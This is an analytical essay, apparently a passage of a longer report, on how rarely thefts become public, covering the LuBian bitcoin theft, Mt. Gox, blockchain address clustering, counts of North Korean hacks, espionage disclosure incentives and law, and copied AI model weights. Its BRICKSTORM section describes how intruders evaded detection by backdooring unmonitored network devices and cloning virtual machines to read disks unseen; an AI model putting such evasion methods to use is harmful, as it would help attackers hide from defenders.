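The argument that few thefts of coins stay hidden depends on outsiders recognising a theft and saying so publicly. They did both within about an hour in the Binance case, but took more than four years to do so after the mining pool LuBian lost 127,426 bitcoin, then worth about $3.5 billion, in December 2020.

### LuBian's missing coins

On Bitcoin, the node that completes a block earns new coins. A mining pool is a set of machines that look for blocks together. According to Arkham (2025), the mining pool LuBian had machines in China and Iran and almost 6% of the network's computing power in May 2020.

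It protected its coins with keys that a stranger could guess. *Update #7* (Reitter, 2024), a post from the research group Milk Sad, found that each key came from one of only about 4.3 billion (2^32) starting values, compared with 2^256 for a sound key of that type. A gaming computer could try them all in a few days.

On 28 December 2020, over 90% of LuBian's bitcoin left its wallets. About $6 million more in bitcoin and USDT followed the next day. On 31 December LuBian moved its remaining 11,886 bitcoin to new wallets. A bitcoin transaction can carry a short message, and LuBian then spent 1.4 bitcoin sending 1,516 transactions to ask the thief for the coins back. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center dates these messages to early 2021 and July 2022, and says LuBian offered payment in them.

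LuBian made no other public statement, but its main payout address appeared on public lists of mining addresses, and journalists had written about its sudden rise. Baird recalls in *Arkham links $3.5bn Bitcoin theft to quiet exit of Chinese mining giant* that when LuBian stopped mining in early 2021, observers blamed regulators in China and Iran.

In April 2024, Reitter came close to finding the theft. He reported an outflow of about 50,700 bitcoin on 28 December 2020 and linked the wallets to lubian.com through text the pool had put in its mining rewards. He thought the withdrawal was suspicious but wouldn't call it a theft. Bitcoin's price had just reached a record, and mining payouts to the wallets had stopped at the same time, so the owners might have sold their coins. Arkham first reported a theft on 2 August 2025.

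A public transfer can be recognised as a theft only if someone knows whose address it came from and that the owner hadn't agreed to it. In LuBian's case, Reitter had a good idea whose address it was but still couldn't tell whether the transfer was a theft. The messages showed that the owner hadn't agreed to it, and Arkham (2026) attributes the discovery to them. Another thief who had guessed the keys could have faked a few messages, but Arkham doubted that anyone would spend 1.4 bitcoin on a hoax.

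Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a group of more than 227,000 weak wallets that held small sums. Somebody emptied them, mostly between December 2023 and January 2025. The researcher suspects that thieves waited for low transaction fees, but can't confirm it until an owner comes forward.

Outsiders can sometimes recognise a theft from the pattern of transfers, without knowing who the owners were. In the Coldcard thefts, coins left 1,196 addresses within 41 minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The firm Galaxy Research analysed the pattern and connected it with the flaw in the device. LuBian's withdrawal was harder to recognise as a theft because one owner emptying its own wallets would have looked much the same.

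LuBian had already lost more than twice as much as Bybit when the press called the Bybit theft of February 2025 the largest in cryptocurrency history. Any list of the largest thefts compiled between 2021 and mid-2025 therefore left out the biggest one. LuBian apparently had few people to answer to. Even very large thefts can be called "fully observed" only when the owner is a firm that has to answer to customers.

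### Who took them

In October 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against Chen Zhi, head of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, and revealed that the government held 127,271 bitcoin. *The U.S. Government Has Seized $15 Billion BTC Linked to LuBian* (Grant, 2025) identified them as the coins missing since 2020. Prosecutors allege that Chen used LuBian to launder money from forced-labour scam compounds. He denies the charges.

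The government hasn't said how it got the coins. Bloomberg's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that dozens of parties have claimed them in a federal court in Brooklyn. Chen is one of them, and his lawyers have asked the judge to make the government explain how it got them. The ledger is little help in answering that question. An analyst told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that it shows the coins lying untouched until mid-2024, when they moved to a new set of wallets.

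CryptoSlate's *No credible evidence US government hacked Chinese Bitcoin wallets* sets out three possibilities. An unknown thief may have guessed the keys in 2020, and investigators may have obtained them later from a seized device or a cooperating witness. Chen's own network may have moved the coins in what only looked like a hack. Or the US government may have taken the coins in the first place, as the Chinese agency alleges.

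According to Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025), the agency mainly argues that an ordinary criminal would have cashed in sooner. This is weak evidence, because a thief may lose the keys or be afraid to touch coins that so many people could trace. The messages are evidence against an internal transfer, since someone faking a theft would want an audience and hardly anyone seems to have read them for years. But they could have been meant for Chen's business partners.

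In October 2025 Arkham still thought that a third party had taken the coins, but by August 2026 it was referring in passing to an inside job. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that it was still unclear whether the event was a hack, an internal theft or a government operation.

A count of intrusions by outsiders should include LuBian as one theft if the first account is correct, but not if insiders moved the coins. Everyone agrees on how many coins moved and when, but that doesn't settle whether to include it.

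### False books at Mt. Gox

LuBian could keep quiet because it had no crowd of depositors asking for their money. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, had many depositors and still hid its losses for more than two years. When it filed for bankruptcy in February 2014, it reported about 850,000 bitcoin missing, and it later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet.

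Most of the rest had left long before. US prosecutors, who charged two Russian men in 2023, say the main theft began in September 2011 and took about 647,000 bitcoin. Customers saw only the balances in the exchange's database. They had no full list of its addresses, so they couldn't compare those balances with the coins on the ledger. New deposits covered withdrawals. In 2019 a Tokyo court convicted Mark Karpelès, who ran the exchange, of falsifying its electronic records but acquitted him of embezzlement.

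Mt. Gox had lost about 80,000 other bitcoin in March 2011. WizSec (2020), a group that investigated the collapse, wrote that the exchange's founder told Karpelès about this theft in a chat message on 3 March. The bankruptcy trustee and the Japanese police both knew of it, and lawyers had discussed it in court, but the trustee had never published it. The coins hadn't moved since, and some people guessed that the thieves had lost the keys, so long dormancy alone doesn't show that a government took the coins.

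What happened at Mt. Gox would be harder to repeat today, because firms such as Arkham label the main wallets of large exchanges and would see them emptying. Anyone estimating a base rate who records Mt. Gox as a single theft in 2014 makes the years from 2011 to 2013 look safer than they were and misses at least one theft.

### When outsiders speak first, and when nobody does

Outsiders have sometimes exposed a theft that the victim had not disclosed. In July 2025 an investigator who uses the name ZachXBT wrote that about $44 million had left the Indian exchange CoinDCX some 17 hours earlier. The exchange confirmed the theft soon afterwards, saying that the money had come from an internal operating account and that it would cover the loss from its own reserves. Customers could still withdraw their money, so they had no reason to notice the theft.

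SBI Crypto, a Japanese mining business, lost about $21 million on 24 September 2025. ZachXBT reported the suspicious transfers a week later, and SBI Crypto had said nothing publicly in the meantime.

These cases support the claim that outsiders will report thefts. They also suggest that few people may be watching when the victim is smaller than Binance, since the same unpaid investigator was the first to report both. We don't know how many similar transfers he has missed.

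Even a large theft can go unnoticed for days. In March 2022, thieves took about $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for an online game. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives the detection time as six days. The transfers were public, but the operator found out only when a user tried to withdraw coins and couldn't.

Some currencies hide the details of payments from outsiders. A Monero transaction conceals the amount, pays it to a one-time address and mixes the coin being spent with 15 decoys, so an outsider can see only that a payment took place. On 1 September 2023 a thief emptied the wallet from which the Monero project paid its volunteers, taking coins worth about $460,000. The project noticed four weeks later and told the public on 2 November. If it had said nothing, no tracing firm could have revealed the theft. The public relies on the owner's disclosure to learn of a Monero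 theft almost as much as it does to learn of a stolen file.

An exchange's private books can also make a theft of ordinary bitcoin look like normal business. In the summer of 2013, hackers used a flaw in BitFunder, a site for trading shares in bitcoin ventures, to credit their accounts with profits they hadn't earned. They then withdrew about 6,000 bitcoin. The withdrawals were on the ledger, but outsiders couldn't know that the balances behind them were false. The operator, Jon Montroll, hid the loss from his customers and lied about it to the SEC. He pleaded guilty in 2018.

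### Calling it a hack

Counts that rely on owners' reports can also include thefts that never happened. In March 2021 Meerkat Finance, an investment service about a day old, announced that a hacker had emptied its vaults of roughly $31 million. The public ledger showed that the change that opened the vaults came from the account the developers had used to set them up. The project's website then disappeared. Someone who said he was a developer later called the whole thing an experiment and promised refunds. The ledger record made outsiders suspicious, but a thief with a copy of the developers' key could have left the same record.

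Investigators also make the opposite mistake and take intrusions for inside jobs. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, this happened at first with at least five major exchange hacks, because the attackers knew so much about the firms. North Korea also gets its own workers hired at cryptocurrency companies under false names. The report attributes the $62 million theft from Munchables, a blockchain game, to such a worker. That thief was both an employee and an intruder, so an estimator needs a rule for such cases before counting.

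The count wrongly includes inside jobs reported as hacks and omits real intrusions mistaken for inside jobs. There is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The omissions are likely to shrink over time because investigators keep working on large thefts, whereas a founder who stole the money and claimed a hack may never be investigated.

### How tracers group addresses

To identify a thief, tracers usually start by working out which addresses belong to the same owner. Their main rule for bitcoin is that a payment combining coins from several addresses probably has one owner, as Nakamoto conceded in 2008. If one payment combines addresses A and B and another combines B and C, a tracer puts all three in one group. The rule fails when several people build a payment together, and some privacy services arrange such payments to defeat it.

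Another rule tracers use is to follow the change. Bitcoin users have to spend each earlier receipt whole, so someone who pays 3 coins out of a receipt of 10 normally sends the other 7 to a new address of their own. The tracer has to guess which of the two outputs is the change. Ethereum payments normally come from one account and need no change, so tracers there rely more on where an account's money came from and where it went.

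Meiklejohn and colleagues tested these rules in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), partly by trading with known businesses to learn their addresses. Their first version of the change rule joined Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and several unrelated companies into one giant group. They added exceptions until the estimated error rate fell from 13% to well under 1%.

A low error rate per link can still produce errors in a large group. Suppose each link has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and errors are independent. The probability that a group built from 5,000 links contains at least one wrong link is then 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. Most wrong links would add only a few addresses, but one to an exchange's wallet could add the addresses of millions of customers.

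Commercial tracing firms don't publish their full methods, and a US court has examined how far to trust those methods. Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog, challenged the tracing software of Chainalysis, and a witness from the company couldn't give a statistical error rate for it. In February 2024 the judge ruled, without establishing an error rate, that the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear alongside other evidence. The jury convicted Sterlingov the next month.

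Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) came closer to one in *Ghost Clusters*. They compared the groups of addresses in Chainalysis's software with the true addresses of illegal services, known from police seizures. The software had found most of the addresses and wrongly added few. That is encouraging, but a market that takes thousands of payments is easier to map than a thief who is trying to hide. Even a correct group of addresses also doesn't show who holds the keys.

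### From addresses to North Korea

Tracers link two thefts when coins from both reach the same address. A day after the Bybit theft, ZachXBT showed that some of the stolen coins had gone to the same address as coins from an earlier theft at the exchange Phemex. The same people were behind both thefts, unless two thieves shared a launderer.

Laundering habits are weaker evidence. The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* cites Chainalysis as saying that North Korea moves stolen funds in chunks of about $500,000 and prefers Chinese-language services, while other thieves typically move $1 million to $10 million at a time. Another thief could copy these habits or hire the same launderers. The reasoning also becomes circular if analysts assign thefts to North Korea because they fit the profile, then count those thefts as evidence for the profile.

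Investigators can avoid this circular reasoning by using evidence from outside the ledger. Before the Bybit theft, intruders had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to approve payments, and investigators found malicious files on it. Such files can match malware from earlier intrusions. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages or watched the servers that the intruders used, though they rarely publish such evidence.

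On 31 October 2026, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI said without qualification that North Korea "was responsible" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The bureau had worked with the US Secret Service and the tax authority's criminal investigators. It also published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked companies to block them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Anyone can check where the coins at those addresses came from, but press accounts of the statement don't explain how the FBI knew who controlled the addresses.

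North Korea denied involvement in the Binance hack on 3 November. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). She also suggested that the United States could benefit from the recovered coins (Yonhap, 2026, *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'*). A South Korean official thought it unusual for her to make a statement at all.

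North Korea's denial hardly changes the odds, because it has denied most such accusations and would probably have denied this one whether or not it was guilty. The attribution is probably right. The fake recruiter and the infected test assignment match the group's known methods, and the FBI had followed the same group through several earlier thefts. But accepting the attribution mostly means trusting the FBI, whereas outsiders measured the size of the theft themselves.

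The thief's identity matters for estimating how often a capable state succeeds, but not for an insurer's estimate of thefts per firm-year. The counts available for the first estimate differ a good deal.

### One hundred thefts or 263

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 incidents since 2017. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes a count of 263 from 2016 to early 2026 to Taylor Monahan, the researcher who alerted Tether during the Binance theft. The Hacker News' *FBI Links North Korea's TraderTraitor to Record $6.43 Billion Binance Crypto Heist* (2026) cites a sum of money from Elliptic, another tracing firm, but no count.

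| Count | Period | Incidents | Amount stolen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 2026 | 100 | $12.8 billion | TRM Labs |
| Monahan | 2016 to early 2026 | 263 | $6.75 billion | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* |
| Chainalysis | 2023 | not given | $660.5 million | The Record |
| Chainalysis | 2024 | 47 | $1.34 billion | The Record |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | not given | at least $2.02 billion | The Record |
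| *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | 2025 | 79 | $2.06 billion | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* |
| Elliptic | "recent years", before Binance | not given | over $6.5 billion | The Hacker News |

Monahan's figure of $6.75 billion is also Chainalysis's running total at the end of 2025. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* may have combined her count with Chainalysis's dollar total, so dividing the total by the count wouldn't give a reliable average.

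The dollar totals are fairly close. Excluding Binance, TRM's total is about $6.4 billion, nearly the same as Elliptic's. Through the end of 2025 it is $5.4 billion, and Chainalysis's is a quarter higher. The incident counts differ much more. The table lists 47 incidents for 2024 and 79 for 2025, and this two-year total of 126 is more than TRM finds in almost ten years. TRM can hardly have missed so many thefts that its competitors know about, so it must be counting a narrower set of incidents.

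The size of the thefts probably explains much of the gap. Five thefts make up $9.1 billion of TRM's total, which leaves $3.7 billion for the other 95, or about $39 million each. If Monahan's 163 additional incidents averaged $1 million, they would add little more than 1% to TRM's total. Leaving them out would then barely change an estimate of how much money North Korea has stolen, but it would understate how often its hackers succeed.

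According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, mainstream counts omit hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals, company founders and small blockchain projects. A rate per firm-year should leave out a theft from a founder's personal savings, so the mainstream counts may be better for that estimate even though they are less complete.

People who count thefts also have to decide what makes one incident. The Coldcard thefts could be counted as a single incident or as more than a thousand, and the thefts linked to the LastPass breach as one or as more than 150.

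Counts also differ because analysts use different standards of proof. One may wait for a government to name North Korea, while another accepts a shared address or a familiar style of laundering. The stricter standard excludes most small thefts, since they rarely get a government's attention, but the looser one includes thefts by others. Even under the stricter standard, the count for a past year can change, because a government may attribute a theft months after it happened.

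Late discoveries also change the totals. TRM says North Korea took 7% of the money stolen in hacks worldwide in 2020. Analysts blame North Korea for the theft of about $280 million from the exchange KuCoin that year. If that was 7%, the world total was about $4 billion, which is plausible only if TRM now includes the LuBian theft. Without it, the total would be nearer $500 million, and North Korea's share would be more than half.

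The record of small thefts cannot be assumed complete. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts 656 security incidents of all kinds across the industry in 2025, but that includes only those somebody recognised and reported, and a small owner who loses coins may tell no one. Comparing analysts' lists entry by entry would show which thefts each had missed, and the overlap could help estimate how many they had all missed. This requires access to the lists, but Chainalysis declined to tell The Record which thefts it had attributed to North Korea in 2025 besides the best-known ones.

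## Why most espionage never enters the public record

When a spy copies a file, the public may never hear of it, because the owner either doesn't notice or keeps quiet. If owners noticed half of these thefts and disclosed a quarter of the ones they noticed, and outsiders revealed none of the rest, one theft in eight would become public. Better monitoring can raise the share of thefts that owners notice, but disclosure laws mainly affect the share of noticed thefts that owners disclose, because nobody can report a theft they don't know about.

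When coins are stolen from a large exchange, the exchange usually notices because its balance falls, and the theft usually becomes public because outsiders can see the transfer. Copying a file neither reduces what the victim holds nor creates a transfer that outsiders can see.

### Thefts the owner doesn't notice

The best-known figures on time inside come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The median time inside was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days, or about 17 weeks, compared with the six to eight weeks SEAL estimated for three cryptocurrency thefts.

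A spy who hopes to return to a network has no reason to tell anyone about the break-in. Criminals who want money usually have to reveal themselves to get it, as a gang that encrypts a company's files does when it demands a ransom. Mandiant found that attackers told the victim about the break-in in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases.

Another 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves, and 34% heard from an outside party. So among victims whom the attacker didn't tell, about two in five depended on an outsider. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, and the proportion for espionage alone could be quite different. An outsider also has less evidence of espionage than Taylor Monahan had in the Binance case. To warn a spy's victim, they must usually have found the spy's servers or tools somewhere else.

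### More than a year inside

Some of the intrusions behind the 122-day median lasted much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a spying campaign that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. The victims were mostly American law firms, software and technology companies, and firms that do office work for other companies. The intruders, whom Google's researchers suspect of having links to China, used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and stayed undetected for 393 days on average.

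The intruders avoided detection partly by putting their backdoor on network devices that couldn't run the security software companies install on laptops and ordinary servers. Many network devices have this limitation, and security teams often don't monitor them at all.

The intruders also got around the security software on important servers. Many companies run their servers as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and manage them from one central system. In at least two cases, the intruders used that system to clone a server. They could then read the clone's disk without switching the clone on, so its security software never ran. In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruders deleted the clone 28 minutes after they started making it.

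To steal source code, the intruders logged in to internal code stores with genuine credentials and downloaded it, much as an employee might.

In several cases, the backdoor was gone from the infected machines by the time investigators looked, and they found it only in old backups. A victim without backups from the right months might have found nothing. At another organisation, the intruders noticed that an investigation had begun and installed a new copy of the backdoor, set to stay silent until a date months away.

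### Why the true times are longer

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. An organisation that never suspects a break-in doesn't hire Mandiant, so it can't appear in the sample.

Even the intrusions in the sample may have lasted longer than measured. Mandiant says logs are typically kept for 90 days, which covers less than the last quarter of a 393-day stay. Investigators of the BRICKSTORM cases often couldn't determine how the intruders got in, so some stays probably began before the earliest surviving trace.

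Leaving out the intrusions nobody found has a larger effect. Suppose investigators find 100 spies, after a median of 122 days, and another 50 go undiscovered. The median for all 150 is then about the upper quartile of the 100 known cases, which could be far above 122 days. If more than 100 go undiscovered, the median doesn't exist, because most of the spies are never found.

The average time inside is also a very poor guide to how many spies get caught. Suppose that each month an intruder has a 1% chance of being found and a 7% chance of leaving for good unnoticed. One in eight intruders is eventually found, after an average of 12.5 months, or about 380 days. If instead no intruder ever leaves and the monthly chance of being found is 8%, all of them are eventually found, after the same average time. An average of 393 days would fit either case.

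An intrusion can take much longer to discover than the spy's stay lasted. Someone who copies one file and leaves after a week gives the owner few chances to notice, and may never be counted. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent spies who stayed for a long time.

Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. There may have been more spying, or investigators may have become better at finding it. The search for the BRICKSTORM backdoor could account for some of the increase.

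### Reasons to keep quiet

Spies try to keep their victims from discovering a theft, and an owner who does discover one has to decide whether to tell anyone. *Cyber-Ready Boards* (2026), a guide for company directors by the law firm BCLP, lists repairs, lost business, lawsuits, and attention from regulators and the media among the possible consequences of an intrusion. The company faces the repairs and lost business either way, but it may avoid the rest by keeping quiet, so victims often want to keep thefts from the public.

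Whether a victim gains by staying silent depends on how likely the theft is to come out anyway. Let a be the damage to the victim from disclosing the theft now, b the damage if someone else reveals it later, and c the chance that someone does. Silence does less damage on average if c × b < a. If being found out doubles the damage, silence is better for the victim whenever c is below 50%. For a theft from Binance's hot wallets, c is practically 100%, so the firm could gain nothing by hiding it for long. For a copied file, c might be 5%, and disclosure would then be better only if being found out did more than twenty times as much damage.

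Companies also have better reasons to wait. An announcement alerts the intruder that the breach has been discovered, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy advises keeping an incident quiet until the victim has contained it and closed the way in. Investigators may ask a company to stay quiet while they watch the intruder or look for other victims. These reasons justify a delay of weeks or months, but a company that has waited that long may find it easy to stay silent.

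Some victims don't even tell the police in confidence. When the FBI got into the systems of the ransomware gang Hive, it found that only about a fifth of the gang's victims had reported the attack, although all of them knew about it.

### What the law compels

Most breach laws protect people whose personal data has been exposed. Every US state requires companies to notify those people, and EU law gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a personal data breach that may put people at risk. A chip design or a file of model weights usually contains no customer records, so a company can lose its most valuable secret without having to notify anyone under these laws.

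Public companies must also disclose material incidents to investors. Under an SEC rule that took effect in December 2023, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. As Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* explains, the company then has four business days to disclose it, counted from that decision rather than from the discovery of the break-in. A rival with a copied design may take years to damage the owner's sales, or may never do so, so a company can honestly decide that the theft isn't material.

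The US Attorney General can delay disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety, normally for 60 days at most, according to Gibson Dunn (2023). F5, which makes equipment that manages network traffic, received such a delay after a state-backed group broke into its systems. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, says the company learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025. The intruders had had long-term access and had copied some of F5's source code and information about flaws it was still fixing. The Justice Department approved the delay on 12 September, and F5 told the public on 15 October, 67 days after finding out.

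Investors then sued, and Hagens Berman's *FFIV Shareholder Notice* (2025) announced the class action in December. The law firm has questioned whether F5 should have decided earlier that the incident was material. The firm, which has an interest in blaming F5 for the loss, says the shares dropped 7.8% in one day after further news in late October. Executives at other companies may conclude that disclosing a theft, even after an approved delay, can lead to a lawsuit.

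Banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to drop the incident rule. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) cited the petition in April 2026. According to LexBlog, the groups argue that public disclosure undermines confidential reporting to the government and that the delay procedure is so narrow that it interferes with investigations. The concern about investigations is reasonable, because an announcement can warn the intruder. But the rule is one of the few that can bring the theft of a company's own secrets into the public record, and without it estimators would have even less to count.

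Reports to other agencies generally stay confidential. A pending rule would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The rule was still under White House review in November 2026, more than a year after its legal deadline. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and CISA can keep voluntary reports from other organisations confidential. A government with these reports could estimate theft rates much better than the public can.

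### OpenAI's internal messages

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

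Executives told the staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the newspaper's two anonymous sources, the executives made that decision because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

The first reason closely matches the breach laws, which protect other people's data and not a company's own ideas. The SEC's incident rule for public companies didn't exist yet, and OpenAI was private. Some newer laws do give AI developers reporting duties. The second reason is harder to assess. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they hadn't asked the FBI, which could have compared the intrusion with others it knew about.

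The theft became public about fifteen months after the staff meeting, and only because people inside OpenAI talked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety there, wrote to the board after the breach that the company wasn't doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, for reasons the two sides dispute. He mentioned the breach on a podcast, and the two anonymous sources gave the newspaper the details. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had never reported it publicly.

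The public learned of this only because employees were worried enough to speak to a reporter. A company whose employees were less worried might have kept the same secret indefinitely.

### Inferring attacks that companies withheld

Researchers can't count attacks that companies have kept hidden, but they can study the ones that came out later. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company knew for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider found out.

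Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack itself, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders exposed one it had withheld. This suggests that companies tend to disclose minor attacks and hide serious ones. Estimates of the damage and an index based on the type and number of stolen records also suggested that the withheld attacks were more serious.

The study then used these figures to work out when a manager would disclose an attack. Suppose investors think a silent company has a probability P of hiding an attack, and expect a hidden attack to cost L on average. They will value the company's shares lower by P × L. A manager who knows of an attack gains by disclosing it if the real loss is smaller than P × L, and by hiding it if the loss is larger. The manager therefore switches from disclosing to hiding at a loss of T = P × L, which gives P =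 T/L.

Amir and colleagues used 3.56% for L. They assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the threshold T, so T is twice the average disclosed loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%. P is then 1.44/3.56, or about 40%. Over the first three days, the average disclosed loss was 0.33% and L was 1.47%, which makes P about 45%.

This result means that managers would find it worthwhile to disclose an attack only if investors already put the chance of one at about 40% or more. Investors seldom suspect a particular company that strongly, so managers will usually prefer to stay silent about a serious attack. The 40% figure is not the share of attacks that companies hide.

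The figure is also rough. If disclosed losses aren't spread evenly, the method gives only a minimum of about 20%. Part of the 3.56% fall may have been a punishment for hiding the attack, and outsiders may be more likely to discover the worst attacks. Either would make L too high and P too low.

The sample contains little espionage. In 206 of the 276 cases, intruders got access to confidential information such as card numbers, medical records or passwords. Customers and banks often notice when criminals use such data, and may have exposed many of the 47 attacks that companies withheld. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a copied design, so companies probably withhold such thefts more often than they withheld the attacks in this sample.

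Requests from investigators don't explain the silence either, because the study found none among the withheld cases. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that company insiders traded shares before withheld attacks became public. Insiders did this less where state law clearly required disclosure and more where managers had discretion. Some managers evidently knew the attacks were bad news and took advantage of the delay.

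The SEC's 2023 rule was meant to leave less to discretion. The law firm Debevoise has counted the filings since then, and *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) reports that 26 companies had disclosed an incident under the mandatory heading by 11 February 2025. By May 2026 the number was 29, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, an increase of only three in fifteen months. Over the whole period, 50 companies voluntarily disclosed incidents that they hadn't judged material.

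In May 2024, SEC staff encouraged companies to use a separate heading for incidents of unknown or minor importance, so the slowdown doesn't show that companies became more secretive. But 29 companies in 29 months is still a small number out of the several thousand that have to follow the rule. Perhaps few intrusions matter to investors, or companies rarely conclude that they do. The filings don't show which is true, and neither explanation helps estimate how many files spies have copied.

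### The espionage that does surface

Some espionage does become public. Google published its findings on BRICKSTORM, F5 told its investors about its breach, and a newspaper revealed the break-in at OpenAI. Governments sometimes expose spying by their rivals. Thieves may also publish what they took, which is how the CIA learned that it had lost a collection of hacking tools. Nobody has directly measured how much espionage stays hidden, so the claim that most of it does is a judgement. It is probably right, given how many things have to go wrong for the spy and the victim before the public hears anything.

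These routes reveal some kinds of cases more often than others. F5 could hardly have kept quiet for good, because its customers needed to protect themselves against whoever had read about the flaws in its products. CISA ordered federal agencies to check their F5 equipment on the day F5 disclosed the theft, according to a letter from Senator Cassidy to the company. A firm that lost only its own research would have had no customers to warn.

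Security firms also find campaigns with many victims more easily, because they can search for a known tool, as SentinelOne did after the LayerZero breach. Google released a scanner for the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which some organisations found in their old backups. The intruders made searching harder by using different internet addresses for each victim. A spy who breaks into a single company with an employee's password may leave no tool to search for.

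Even a published report on an espionage campaign may not help estimate how often companies are robbed. Yoder and colleagues removed the details that would identify Mandiant's customers, so the public knows a good deal about how the spies worked but not which companies they robbed. An estimate requires the number of victims and the number of comparable companies that escaped, and a report on methods may include neither.

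The known record of espionage therefore overrepresents long campaigns against several organisations at once, and thefts that put customers or the public at risk, compared with thefts in which someone copied a single file from a private company and used it discreetly.

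## Copied model weights: what the owner can miss and what could reveal the copy

Copying a weights file doesn't change the original, so examining the original can't reveal the theft. The owner has to look for evidence in records of who opened the file and what left the network, or in what the thief later does with the copy.

### Taking and copying

Coins, like model weights, are data, and anyone can download the whole ledger. The rule that a coin can be spent only once makes it exclusive, but no network tracks who may run a set of weights. A stolen copy runs as well as the original on any suitable computer.

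A thief can copy a private key as quietly as a weights file, but the key is valuable only for the coins it controls. Taking the money therefore eventually exposes the theft, whereas a thief can use copied weights and keep the copy secret.

An owner who suspects that someone has copied a key can make the copy worthless by moving the coins before the thief does. But copied model weights will still run even if the developer changes every password in the company. Training a better model makes the copy less valuable over time, but the copy can still do everything it could before.

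| | Coins | Private key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner still have it after the theft? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What must the thief do in public to benefit? | Move the coins, which is the theft itself | Move the coins later | Nothing |
| What can the owner do about the stolen copy? | Ask others to freeze the coins | Move the coins to a new key first | Very little |

### The CIA's hacking tools

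On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal review, concluded that an employee had copied the files in spring 2016 and that the agency hadn't known until the announcement. If the employee had given the files to a foreign government that kept them to itself, the reviewers wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They thought the same was true of most of the data on similar agency systems.

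The network that held the tools did not record what its users did. Users shared administrators' passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. As a result, the CIA couldn't measure the theft even after learning of it. Its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, an almost 190-fold difference. By contrast, outsiders measured the coins missing from Binance to within half a percent in an evening.

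The reviewers had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have a folder of finished tools, partly because it filled several terabytes, about as much as the largest model weights, which made it harder to export. This is only weak evidence that size protects a file, because the folder was also better guarded than the rest, and if the employee really took 34 terabytes, taking a few more would not have been much harder.

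The CIA had little reason to exaggerate what it failed to detect, so its review is good evidence that a capable organisation can miss the copying of a very large amount of data. It is weaker evidence about AI developers today, who probably keep better records of access to their weights than the CIA kept on that network in 2016.

### Linwei Ding's uploads

Google kept records, but it still took 19 months to discover that one of its engineers had copied files. Linwei Ding worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. According to the indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network, but Ding copied the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

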